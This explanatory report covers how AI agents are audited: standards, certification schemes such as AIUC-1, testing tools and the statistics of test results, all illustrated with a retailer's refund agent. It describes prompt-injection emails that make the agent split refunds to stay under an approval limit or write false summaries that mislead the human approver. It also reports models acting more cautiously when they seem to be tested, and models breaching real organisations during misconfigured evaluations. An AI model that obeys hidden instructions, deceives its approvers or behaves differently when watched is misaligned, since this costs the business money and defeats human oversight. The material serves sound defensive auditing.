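Anyone who writes security requirements needs to know what attackers do. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies of real attacks and demonstrations. ATLAS gives each technique an identifier, as CVE does for individual flaws. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, with a separate sub-entry for hidden instructions like those in the refund emails.

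OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes short ranked lists of security risks. Prompt injection ranks first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. A separate list for AI agents, released in December 2025, begins with attacks that hijack an agent's goal. It also includes "human-agent trust exploitation", in which an agent's output misleads the person who is supposed to check it.

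ATLAS and OWASP list attacks rather than requirements a product can comply with, so an auditor can't issue a pass or fail against them. Testers use the catalogues to plan their attacks, and standards writers use them to look for gaps. The OWASP rankings are based largely on expert judgement rather than incident counts, so the first item may not be the one most likely to cost a retailer money.

NIST is developing overlays to address security threats to AI systems. An overlay selects and adapts the relevant controls for a particular situation from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST was still drafting them in early 2026. Once finished, they could spread quickly because federal agencies and their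 assessors already work with the catalogue.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has gone further with its AI Controls Matrix. The first version, from July 2025, had 243 controls in 18 areas. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) set out checks for each control. For the control on filtering hostile inputs, the auditor confirms that the developer has documented its filters, that the filters exist, and that the developer runs regular red-teaming and acts on the results.

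An auditor who follows these guidelines inspects the developer's testing but does not have to attack the system. The wording also leaves room for disagreement. For example, the auditor must confirm "adequate coverage" of prompt attacks, but the guidelines do not specify how many attacks to test or what failure rate is acceptable.

ETSI, a European standards body, published its baseline for AI cyber security as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. It is based on a voluntary code by the UK government. Its 13 principles cover stages from design to the disposal of data and models, and one of them requires developers to make human oversight practical. The standard suits a firm such as the retailer better than the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix because it is shorter.

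### Testing the approval rule

The retailer's rule that refunds above the limit need human approval could come from almost any of these documents. A company following ISO/IEC 42001 would arrive at the rule through its own risk assessment. ETSI's principle on human responsibility also leads to it. The closest requirement in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is D003 on restricting unsafe tool calls, according to *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page that sells preparation for the certificate. The retailer still has to choose the £150 limit itself.

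An auditor first tests the rule's design, or whether it could work as built. The auditor checks that the payment software is set to block a refund of £150.01 until a member of staff approves it with a personal login, and that the agent's own account can't grant approval. The auditor then submits a dummy refund of £180 to see whether the software follows its settings.

Software can do part of this. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluations, describes an automated check that lists every tool an agent can use and reads the permission setting for each. Vendors' manuals describe typical mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns against approving all future operations of one type at once, because this effectively removes human oversight of them. Agno, which makes software for building agents, says that a user who requests a $10,000 refund, for example, shouldn't be able to approve it.

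Next, the auditor tests whether the rule operated over time, as in a SOC 2 type 2 report. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines prescribe steps for model development that also work for refunds. The auditor interviews the people in charge, reads the policy, obtains a complete list of items from the period, checks the list against independent records, and examines a sample.

Here the list would contain every refund above £150 in the past six months. It should come from the payment company, since the agent's own log may have gaps. The auditor compares the total with the bank statements, picks 25 refunds and checks that each was approved before it was paid. If all 25 were, up to 11% of the refunds on the list could still lack prior approval, at 95% confidence. Because the records are electronic, the auditor could remove this sampling uncertainty by checking every refund with one database query.

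A fraudster can still steal from the retailer even when both tests find no problems. Suppose a hidden instruction causes the agent to pay a £290 claim as two refunds of £145. Neither refund needs approval, and neither appears on the auditor's list of refunds above £150. The control worked as the retailer had specified, but the retailer should have limited the total refunded per order.

A fraudster could also deceive the approver instead of trying to get around the limit. The email's hidden text makes the agent write "item returned, photos checked" in its summary, and a busy employee clicks "approve". The records then show a correct approval by an authorised person. Six months of records also show only how the agent handled the emails it received, so the operation test can't distinguish a fragile agent from a robust one if no competent fraudster wrote in during that time.

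The assessor has to attack the agent to learn how it behaves under attack, and has to count split payments and misleading summaries as failures. The test should include the staff, for instance by placing dummy requests with false summaries in their queue. The assessor can learn from the payment records whether a manager switched the rule off during the Christmas rush, which an attack carried out in March can't show.

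### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to audit AI agents by combining document review with attacks on the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company raised $15 million in its first funding round, led by Nat Friedman's investment firm, to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. AIUC describes the standard as the work of a consortium of security chiefs, but arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page by software architects, notes that it is one small company's commercial initiative.

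LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version of AIUC-1, under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. AIUC updates the standard every quarter and has mapped its controls to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents.

The vendor and the assessor first agree on which agent the audit will cover. A gap assessment then compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard. According to an account that the Cloud Security Alliance and Schellman both publish, AIUC's own team does this assessment and then works with the vendor on the gaps. The process typically takes four to eight weeks in total.

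Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that performs these audits, says that an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC itself runs the attacks. Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC approved, also says that it collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. The audit takes place once a year, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

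The amount of testing varies. UiPath, which sells automation software, reports more than 2,000 technical evaluations of its agents, while KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of an internal platform. Neither announcement gives a failure rate, so an outsider can't tell whether the systems resisted every attack or only enough of them to pass.

The totals also combine tests for very different problems. KPMG's 900 tests included tests for invented facts and offensive content as well as prompt injection. If 150 of them were prompt injections and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fraudster who sent 400 similar emails would expect about eight refunds. A buyer should ask how many tests covered the kind of attack that would cost it money, and how many of those the system failed.

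AIUC also decides who may audit. Sensiba received provisional approval in the summer of 2026. AIUC then watched it carry out a "witness audit" of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, and Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November. The method is sound, since UKAS also observes certification bodies at work, but unlike AIUC, UKAS doesn't issue the certificates or sell anything to the companies that hold them.

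Zeltser, a security executive who has written about earlier certificates, finds other weaknesses. The standard does not define "AI agent", so vendors can choose which agent, tools and data flows to submit. They can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

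### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that certified vendors qualify for. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it with the credit-rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings and often received flattering ones before the 2008 financial crisis. When AIUC helps a vendor close gaps, it creates another conflict, because it then tests safeguards that its own staff helped design.

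AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on a certified agent that fails. There is a precedent from the 1890s, when American fire insurers funded the laboratory that became UL, which still tests electrical goods. An insurer can also use the claims it receives to correct a standard that misses the failures people suffer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that insurers with their own capital at stake would judge AI risks better than auditors chosen by developers. However, that proposal would make liability insurance compulsory, whereas AIUC-1 is voluntary for vendors.

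The founders' reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a certified and insured vendor brings in £50,000 a year and a typical claim costs £1 million. If AIUC paid every claim in full, passing a doubtful agent would cost it more than turning the vendor away only if the agent's flaws raised the yearly chance of a claim by more than five percentage points. If another insurer paid 90% of each claim, that threshold would rise to 50 points. AIUC would bear no loss from an agent whose vendor bought only the certificate. Passing doubtful agents could also damage AIUC's reputation, though the rating agencies faced the same risk.

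Combining these roles also has a practical advantage while attacks on agents change so quickly. One small company can revise a standard every quarter and immediately test against the new version, whereas a formal committee would take longer. However, an independent body could take over accrediting auditors from AIUC without slowing the updates.

The first move in that direction came in October 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a partnership between AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the product as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The AICPA can discipline its members for careless work, but it can't discipline AIUC's testers unless they are members too.

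Some companies that help write the AIUC-1 standard also hold certificates for it. UiPath is a "founding technical contributor" to AIUC-1, and KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its certificate. An AIUC founder said at the time that the certificate was "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG. This overlap is normal because industry experts write most technical standards, but it makes the lack of published failure rates harder to excuse.

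### Do management standards certify paperwork?

Critics of ISO/IEC 42001 say that it rewards companies for good documentation regardless of how their AI behaves. Sensiba makes a similar point when it promotes AIUC-1 as combining documentation with technical tests of the AI agent. Sensiba sells audits against both standards, so it benefits if clients decide they need both.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, give the criticism some academic support. They reviewed thirteen frameworks for auditing AI and found that these centred on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that AI agents need. They scored the frameworks against their own benchmark, and the framework they propose reached its top level, so the scores are weak evidence of which framework is best. The finding about documents is easier to accept because it matches the evidence auditors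 collect under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines.

In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, some firms certified to ISO/IEC 27001 still lacked basic security controls. Similarly, the retailer would learn almost nothing from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about what its agent does with a fraudulent email.

Defenders of management standards reply that a test result goes out of date unless someone controls later changes to the system. A vendor that changes its prompts every week will release about 13 versions between two quarterly tests. If nobody records the changes or decides which of them require a new test, the last result may not apply to the current version. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors check that the developer has defined which changes trigger a new audit and that it documents how each version differs from the previous one.

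This reply justifies only the parts of a management standard that keep a test result useful: change control, clear responsibility and follow-up on failed tests. A well-written AI policy doesn't do this. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates, which is sensible for a large contract. A retailer with less time should ask the vendor for its latest attack results and a list of everything that has changed since. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has little value as evidence if the vendor can't produce that list.

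### Requirements for frontier developers

The developers of the most capable models began by writing their own requirements, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. In each framework, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as help with biological weapons, and the safeguards it will add once a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

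An auditor can verify whether a developer kept these promises, but the developer sets the thresholds and can change them. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly disclosed the adjustment. An audit report therefore has to give the date of the framework it used. Thresholds also differ between companies, so two models that pass their audits are not necessarily equally safe.

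The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a common text. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, and its ten commitments require a developer to:

- write a safety framework and assign responsibility for it
- identify and analyse severe risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control
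- decide, by criteria set in advance, whether the remaining risk is acceptable
- protect both the model's behaviour and its weights
- report to the EU's AI Office on each model and on serious incidents

The code also requires developers to use outside evaluators, unless their model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Developers sign voluntarily, but they can use the code to show that they meet duties in EU law. The code still lets each developer define what level of risk is acceptable, so an auditor would again be comparing the company with its own criteria.

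Auditors can assess protection against the theft of model weights using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop a stronger attacker than the last. A developer at SL1 can stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, modelled in the report as 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion.

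Each level makes clear what a defence is for and comes with a list of recommended measures. An auditor can check those measures and can hire a team to imitate a criminal group for a few weeks. Nobody can rehearse a billion-dollar operation, so a finding that a system meets SL5 would rest on expert judgement about the measures. RAND considered SL5 out of reach at the time and expected that reaching it would take years of work with help from governments.

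### How mature the requirements are

Certification is supervised most closely where the requirements reveal least about an AI system's behaviour. National accreditation bodies already oversee certification against ISO/IEC 42001, and the American one has accredited Schellman, among others. AIUC-1 examines behaviour much more closely, but no outside body yet checks AIUC's tests. Companies with AIUC-1 certificates include Fieldguide, whose agents help accountants with audits (Fieldguide, 2026), and the financial software firm BlackLine (Bramwell, 2026).

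| What the requirements bind | Document and version | Maturity stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Supervised, on paper | Accreditation bodies can remove certifiers, but evidence that two certifiers would agree is lacking |
| Organisations | NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | In use | Each company applies the guidance in its own way |
| Security controls | AI Controls Matrix 1.1 (2026), ETSI EN 304 223 (2025), NIST overlays (in draft in early 2026) | Experimental | The texts are new or unfinished, and assessors have little public record of using them |
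| AI agents | AIUC-1 (updated quarterly) | In use | Paying customers hold certificates, but AIUC accredits the auditors and publishes too little to compare results |
| Frontier developers | Companies' own frameworks, EU Code of Practice (2025) | In use | Developers apply them to real releases, but each sets its own thresholds |

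## Which testing tools exist, and how far can their results be trusted?

An assessor could test the refund agent by hand, pasting in hostile emails one at a time and writing down what happens. A test harness automates this work and leaves a record that someone else can check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Inspect* in 2024 as free software for running such tests on language models and agents.

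### How Inspect runs a test

Every Inspect test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* explains. A test of the refund agent would go through these steps:

1. The assessor prepares the dataset, a table with one row per email. Each row holds the input (the email with its hidden instruction) and the target, which is the correct outcome. Here, the correct outcome is that no money goes to any account other than the one that paid for the order.
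2. The solver passes the email to the system under test. With a plain language model, this means sending one prompt and collecting one answer. With an agent, it means a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Inspect can also run agents built with other companies' software, so the assessor may be able to test the vendor's real agent instead of an imitation.
3. The agent uses its tools. The assessor has replaced the order database and the payment system with dummies, and runs risky operations in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can affect.
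4. The scorer compares the outcome with the target and records a pass or a fail.
5. Inspect writes a log with the messages and the score for each email. The assessor can read it in a viewer or load it into a table for analysis.

A test's settings can change its result. In AISI's sample hacking exercise, the model gets up to three attempts and 30 messages, so a pass may mean it succeeded only on the third try. For the refund agent, a tight message limit could hide a flaw, because Inspect might stop the agent before it reached the payment step. Two assessors using different settings could send the same emails to the same agent and report different failure rates. An audit report should give the limits and the number of attempts alongside the score.

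The choice of scorer matters even more. Inspect can search an answer for a particular phrase or have a language model grade it. By default, the model under test grades its own answers. Grading by a model suits the refund agent poorly, because a grader that reads the hostile email also reads the hidden instruction and could follow it too. The assessor can avoid the problem with a few lines of code that compare the dummy payment account with the orders.

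A perfect score can also come from a broken test. If the dummy payment system crashes, the agent will pay no wrongful refunds. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends analysing the transcripts to learn why an agent passed or failed. Inspect Scout, a companion tool, uses a language model to answer a question about every transcript, such as whether the agent refused the request.

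### Tools for other jobs

Inspect runs tests that the assessor supplies, and a firm without security specialists may not have any. garak, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA, comes with its own attacks. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap, a standard program for scanning computer networks. By default, garak's probes collect ten replies to each prompt they send. Its detectors then check the replies for signs of failure, and the user gets a failure rate for each probe.

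garak can connect to most web services that return text, so an assessor could point it at the refund agent. But its detectors examine only the text that comes back. The agent could send £140 to a fraudster while replying "Thank you, we are looking into it", and pass.

A model may also have a low failure rate because it isn't capable enough for an attack to work. In one of NVIDIA's examples, ChatGPT followed many more encoded instructions than an older, weaker model did, probably because the weaker model couldn't decode them.

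Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* suits security specialists who want to build their own attacks, such as conversations that change tactics after each refusal. It takes more skill to use than a scanner, but the vendor of the system being tested can't download these custom attacks in advance to prepare for them.

Petri tests models for bad tendencies, such as deception, across many situations. One language model acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. The first is called the "auditor", although it only evaluates. Anthropic developed Petri and uses it to assess its own Claude models. AISI has used it to study whether models sabotage AI research.

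Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ranked the company's own Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the best-behaved models. Models from Google and OpenAI also judged the transcripts that Anthropic's model judged, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic designed the tool and its default scenarios. In May 2026 Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

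Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, tests complete applications as well as models. The user picks "recipes", each pairing a set of prompts with a way of scoring the replies. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, is gradually adding the tests from its guidelines for AI applications to Moonshot.

Recipes can also turn a score into a grade from A to E. In AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*, the sample recipe for toxic language gives an A to any score from 0 to 19 out of 100. If someone applied that scale to prompt injection, a refund agent that followed the instructions in 19% of hostile emails would get an A.

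Dioptra, from NIST, measures how well models withstand attacks such as altered inputs and poisoned training data. NIST lists third-party auditing among its intended uses. Auditors particularly need its tracking feature, which, according to SC Media, records the origin of every element of an experiment so that another assessor can reproduce the result.

Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, uses language models to search transcripts after a test has finished. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who built it, say in *Introducing Docent* that it helps users find broken tasks and unexpected behaviour within minutes. The language models can miss things, so an assessor should still read a sample of transcripts by hand.

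| Tool | Job | Maintainer | Licence and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs tests on models and agents | UK AI Security Institute | MIT licence; version 0.3.224 (May 2026) still carried a "beta" label |
| garak | Scans for known weaknesses | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0; version 0.15.0 in 2026 |
| PyRIT | Helps specialists build attacks | Microsoft | MIT licence; version 1.1.0 by October 2026 |
| Petri | Tests behaviour in simulated scenarios | Meridian Labs | Open source; version 3.0 (May 2026) |
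| Project Moonshot | Tests applications with benchmarks and attacks | AI Verify Foundation | Apache 2.0; developers were still changing the code in December 2025 |
| Dioptra | Tests robustness and tracks experiments | NIST | NIST's open licence; version 1.1.0 |
| Docent | Analyses transcripts | Transluce | Technical preview since March 2025 |

### What 300 clean results mean

Suppose the vendor has retrained its model, and the assessor gets no wrongful refund from 300 new hostile emails. Let p be the chance that any one email succeeds. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

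(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

For a quick estimate, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%, the assessor would need about 3,000 trials with no successful attempts. Even at a 0.1% success rate, a fraudster who sent 400 emails would have a 33% chance of getting at least one refund.

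The calculation assumes that the 300 trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, that the agent stays the same throughout, that fraudsters write the same mix of emails as the assessor, and that the scorer notices every wrongful refund. Some of these assumptions usually fail in practice.

Replies are not independent when a tool reuses prompts. With garak's default settings, 300 replies come from only 30 prompts. If all ten replies to a prompt always had the same outcome, the assessor would in effect have 30 trials, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to 9.5%. The right figure will usually be between the two. Similarly, each model's 1,086 scores in the Petri 2.0 comparison came from only 181 scenarios, each acted out by two models and scored by three.

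According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, garak now gives confidence intervals for its attack success rates, calculated by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the observed results. This helps when a scan finds some failures. After a clean scan, however, an ordinary bootstrap can draw only passes, so the interval shrinks to zero and the buyer gets no warning of what 300 trials could have missed.

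An average rate also hides differences between emails. A rate of 1% could mean that every hostile email has a 1% chance of working, or that one email in a hundred always works. In the second case, a fraudster who finds the right wording can reuse it against every shop that runs the same agent. So when an email gets a wrongful refund, the assessor should resend it, perhaps 20 times, before reporting a rate.

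### When the scorer makes mistakes

Now suppose that the assessor has no access to the payment records and relies on a language model to read the agent's replies. The model catches a share s of the wrongful refunds. If it finds none in 300 emails, the upper limit on p × s is about 1%, so the upper limit on p is about 1% divided by s.

| Share of wrongful refunds that the scorer catches | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
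|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 87% |

The assessor can estimate the share of failures the scorer catches by giving it transcripts of known failures. If the scorer catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate is 80%. Because the sample is small, the real share could be as low as 56% at 95% confidence, which would put the upper limit on wrongful refunds near 1.8%.

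Scorers also raise false alarms. A scorer that wrongly flags 2% of harmless exchanges would flag about six out of 300 for an agent with no flaw at all. The assessor can correct for both kinds of error:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the scorer flags 9 of the 300 exchanges (3%), catches 80% of real failures and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimated true failure rate is (3% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or about 1.3%. With numbers this small, reading the nine flagged exchanges is better than correcting the average. The refunds the scorer missed are among the other 291, so the assessor should ask again for the payment records.

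A scorer that works in one setting may do worse in another. In 2025, government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other countries jointly tested two models in ten languages. Human reviewers and a separate language model graded the answers, and the institutes found that the grading model's reliability varied between languages. An assessor who had checked a scorer only on English emails would therefore have little reason to trust its scores on Polish ones.

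### Models that respond to the tester

The figures above also rest on the assumption that the agent responds to the assessor as it would to a fraudster. In August 2026 Transluce reported evidence that models don't treat all users alike. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their written reasoning was longer and more critical.

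The effects were small on average, so test results still have value, but the effects matter most for rare failures. An agent that is slightly more cautious during a test could issue no wrongful refunds in response to 300 test emails, when it would have issued two or three in response to the same number from real fraudsters.

Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is not visible in newer models. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he told Krywko.

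That makes it harder to know whether more realistic tests help. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible actions by the model acting them out. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models identified the scenario as a test. However, Anthropic counted only explicit statements, and it has no concrete evidence of how much the changes affect unstated recognition, which is the kind Steinhardt describes.

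Anthropic's changes also caused some models to miss opportunities for misconduct, because the opportunities were now less obvious. These models scored lower for taking drastic action without being asked, but that is weak evidence of what they would do if they noticed an opportunity.

For the refund agent, the assessor can do quite a lot about this by sending the emails from ordinary-looking customer accounts with plausible orders behind them and by giving the agent its live settings. Petri 3.0 has an optional add-on for the same purpose, which runs tests with the real product's instructions and surrounding software.

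Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to also sample a model's behaviour in real use. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. The retailer has good reason to both sample live exchanges and simulate attacks. Sampling is inexpensive and could show that the agent treats customers worse than it treats testers, while simulated attacks can expose a weakness before a fraudster finds it.

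### Faults in the tools and gaps between them

In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit that campaigns for data protection, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, counting guidance and frameworks as well as software as tools. It found that 38% mentioned, recommended or used faulty methods, such as applying a rule of thumb from US employment law as a general test of fairness.

The sample was small, and the faulty methods concerned fairness and explanations of a model's output more than security. But several of the tools came from governments or international bodies, so a tool's method needs checking even when its source is official.

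Existing tools also cover some audit tasks better than others. Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued about 400 tools, found plenty for evaluating systems and setting standards. They saw a need for more tools that help people discover harms, communicate audit results and press for change. A retailer can easily find software that tests an AI system by sending it hostile emails, but it will find less help in working out which kinds of failure would harm its customers most.

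The refund agent failed at the point where text from an email could trigger a payment. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine such connections, either between a system's parts or between the system and its surroundings, and kept 58. Almost two-thirds of these proposed a new method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits lacked an independent outside auditor.

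Many of the documents treated a model's score as the whole system's, which is an abstraction error. Davis and colleagues give the example of an audit that used only measures of the model to assess systems for diagnosing skin cancer. They also cite an earlier count in which 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

These figures describe published research more than commercial practice. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before AIUC-1 existed, and they excluded ISO standards. An accounting firm may do better work for a paying client, but it will have few tested methods to borrow from the literature, and the client usually can't publish enough for anyone else to check the work.

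### Keeping tests contained

An audit can itself cause harm. If the assessor forgets to disconnect the refund agent from the live payment system, a test email could send real money to a stranger. The risk is greater when assessors test whether a model can hack, because they are asking it to do something they must prevent it from doing outside the test. Auditors therefore need tools to contain the system they are testing as well as tools to score it.

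The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides containment into three parts: which tools the model can use, whether it could escape the sandbox into the host machine, and what it can reach over a network. For simple tests, assessors can use containers, which separate programs on a shared machine. The institute recommends virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, for high-risk evaluations.

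A sandbox contains only what runs inside it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* explains that tool calls run in Inspect's own process, while the work a tool does, such as running a command, often needs an isolated environment. If an assessor writes a substitute refund tool but accidentally leaves in the address of the live payment system, the test could pay out real money even though a sandbox is running.

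Serious failures of containment became public in the summer of 2026. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July.

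These developers have far more money and security staff than most audit firms, so a small firm can't assume its own set-up is safe. Before a test, someone should confirm that the sandbox blocks outside connections. During the test, someone with the authority to stop it should watch for such connections. AISI recommends that a senior person responsible for the risk and a technical lead agree on the precautions for each evaluation.

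METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has built some isolation controls into its testing platform. If a test as a whole bars internet access, the platform won't start any task set up to use it, so a task's author can't override the restriction. METR warns that the platform's standard protections don't automatically apply when another provider hosts the sandbox, so users must verify the isolation for each provider.

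Strict containment can make a test less realistic. An agent with no internet access, a nearly empty inbox and a payment system that accepts every request is fairly safe to test, but those oddities may also distinguish the test from real use. The assessor can fill the sandbox with convincing dummy customers, orders and websites, but this takes time and requires knowing what real ones look like.

### How much an audit can rest on tests

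Several evaluators doubt that their methods are good enough. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit concerned with loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation.

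Haste also makes tests less reliable. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology, spent four business days testing OpenAI's Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its assessment as a result. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. A short test makes each statistical problem worse because the assessor has time for fewer prompts and fewer checks on the scorer.

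Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce and chair of an industry group for evaluators, replied that test results are still among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. That may be true, but the best evidence may still not be good enough. Mallen gave a more specific defence, saying that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of goals beyond the task itself.

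Testing is useful mainly because a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If one email gets money out of the refund agent, and the transcript and payment records confirm it, the vendor's claim that nobody can trick the agent is false. No number of passed tests can prove that claim. Auditors can therefore rely on tests to find faults and to check whether a repair stopped the attacks that worked before. To conclude that the agent is secure, they also need something to inspect directly, such as a payment rule that holds whatever the model does.

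Frontier developers often can't offer such a rule. No simple check in ordinary software separates a harmless chemistry question from one that would help a terrorist. For claims like these, the auditor has to depend much more on tests and can honestly draw only a cautious conclusion. The auditor could state that a named team with a given amount of time and access found no way past the safeguards, but not that none exists.

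Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's choice. They also ask auditors to ensure that a test measures what it is meant to measure and resembles real use, and to protect the criteria against gaming. These demands are sensible, but a company that gives an evaluator only four days limits how far the evaluator can meet them.

Tools for running tests have reached the "in use" stage. AISI uses Inspect's sandboxing tools and has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research to adopt them. But sharing these tools doesn't make results comparable, because each assessor still chooses the prompts, limits, number of attempts and scorer.

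Interpreting test results is still "experimental". The statistical methods for handling sample sizes and imperfect scorers are old and reliable, but they can't correct for a model that behaves differently when tested, or for fraudsters who write better emails than the assessor did. Researchers have tried using more realistic scenarios and hiding identities in trials, but nobody has yet shown in routine work that a failure rate measured before launch predicts the rate customers experience afterwards.

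## Which ready-made safeguards exist, and how can an auditor check them?

The refund agent's vendor fixed the flaw by writing its own payment rule. It could also have looked in a mitigation library. Some of these libraries are catalogues that describe measures for a company to build, and others are software that it can install.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how companies that train models can put each control in the alliance's matrix into practice. For example, after a repair, the developer should test again and keep the results from before and after, which an auditor can then ask to see. But the guidelines contain no code, so two developers that follow them can build very different filters, and an auditor has to examine each one from scratch.

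Installed software should save the auditor some of that work, as it does in cyber security. Most companies install a maintained encryption library, such as OpenSSL, instead of writing their own. The library's developers test each numbered release and publish an advisory when someone finds a flaw. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The advisory listed the affected releases (1.0.1 to 1.0.1f) and the release that fixed the flaw (1.0.1g), so an auditor could find most of the exposed servers by reading version numbers.

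AI safeguards have version numbers too, but an auditor can learn much less from them. A new version of a filter may catch some attacks that the old one missed but let through others that it used to stop, and no advisory lists these changes. AI safeguards also come with less support. OpenAI, for instance, does not help companies install or debug its open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on their own machines.

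### Software that reads the messages

Most installable AI safeguards are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. One can check the customer's email before it reaches the refund agent, and another can check the agent's reply before it reaches the customer. Two well-known examples, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are free to download. Llama Guard names the type of harm it detects, such as hate speech. ShieldGemma gives a probability that the text breaks a rule, and the company using it chooses how high a probability will block the text.

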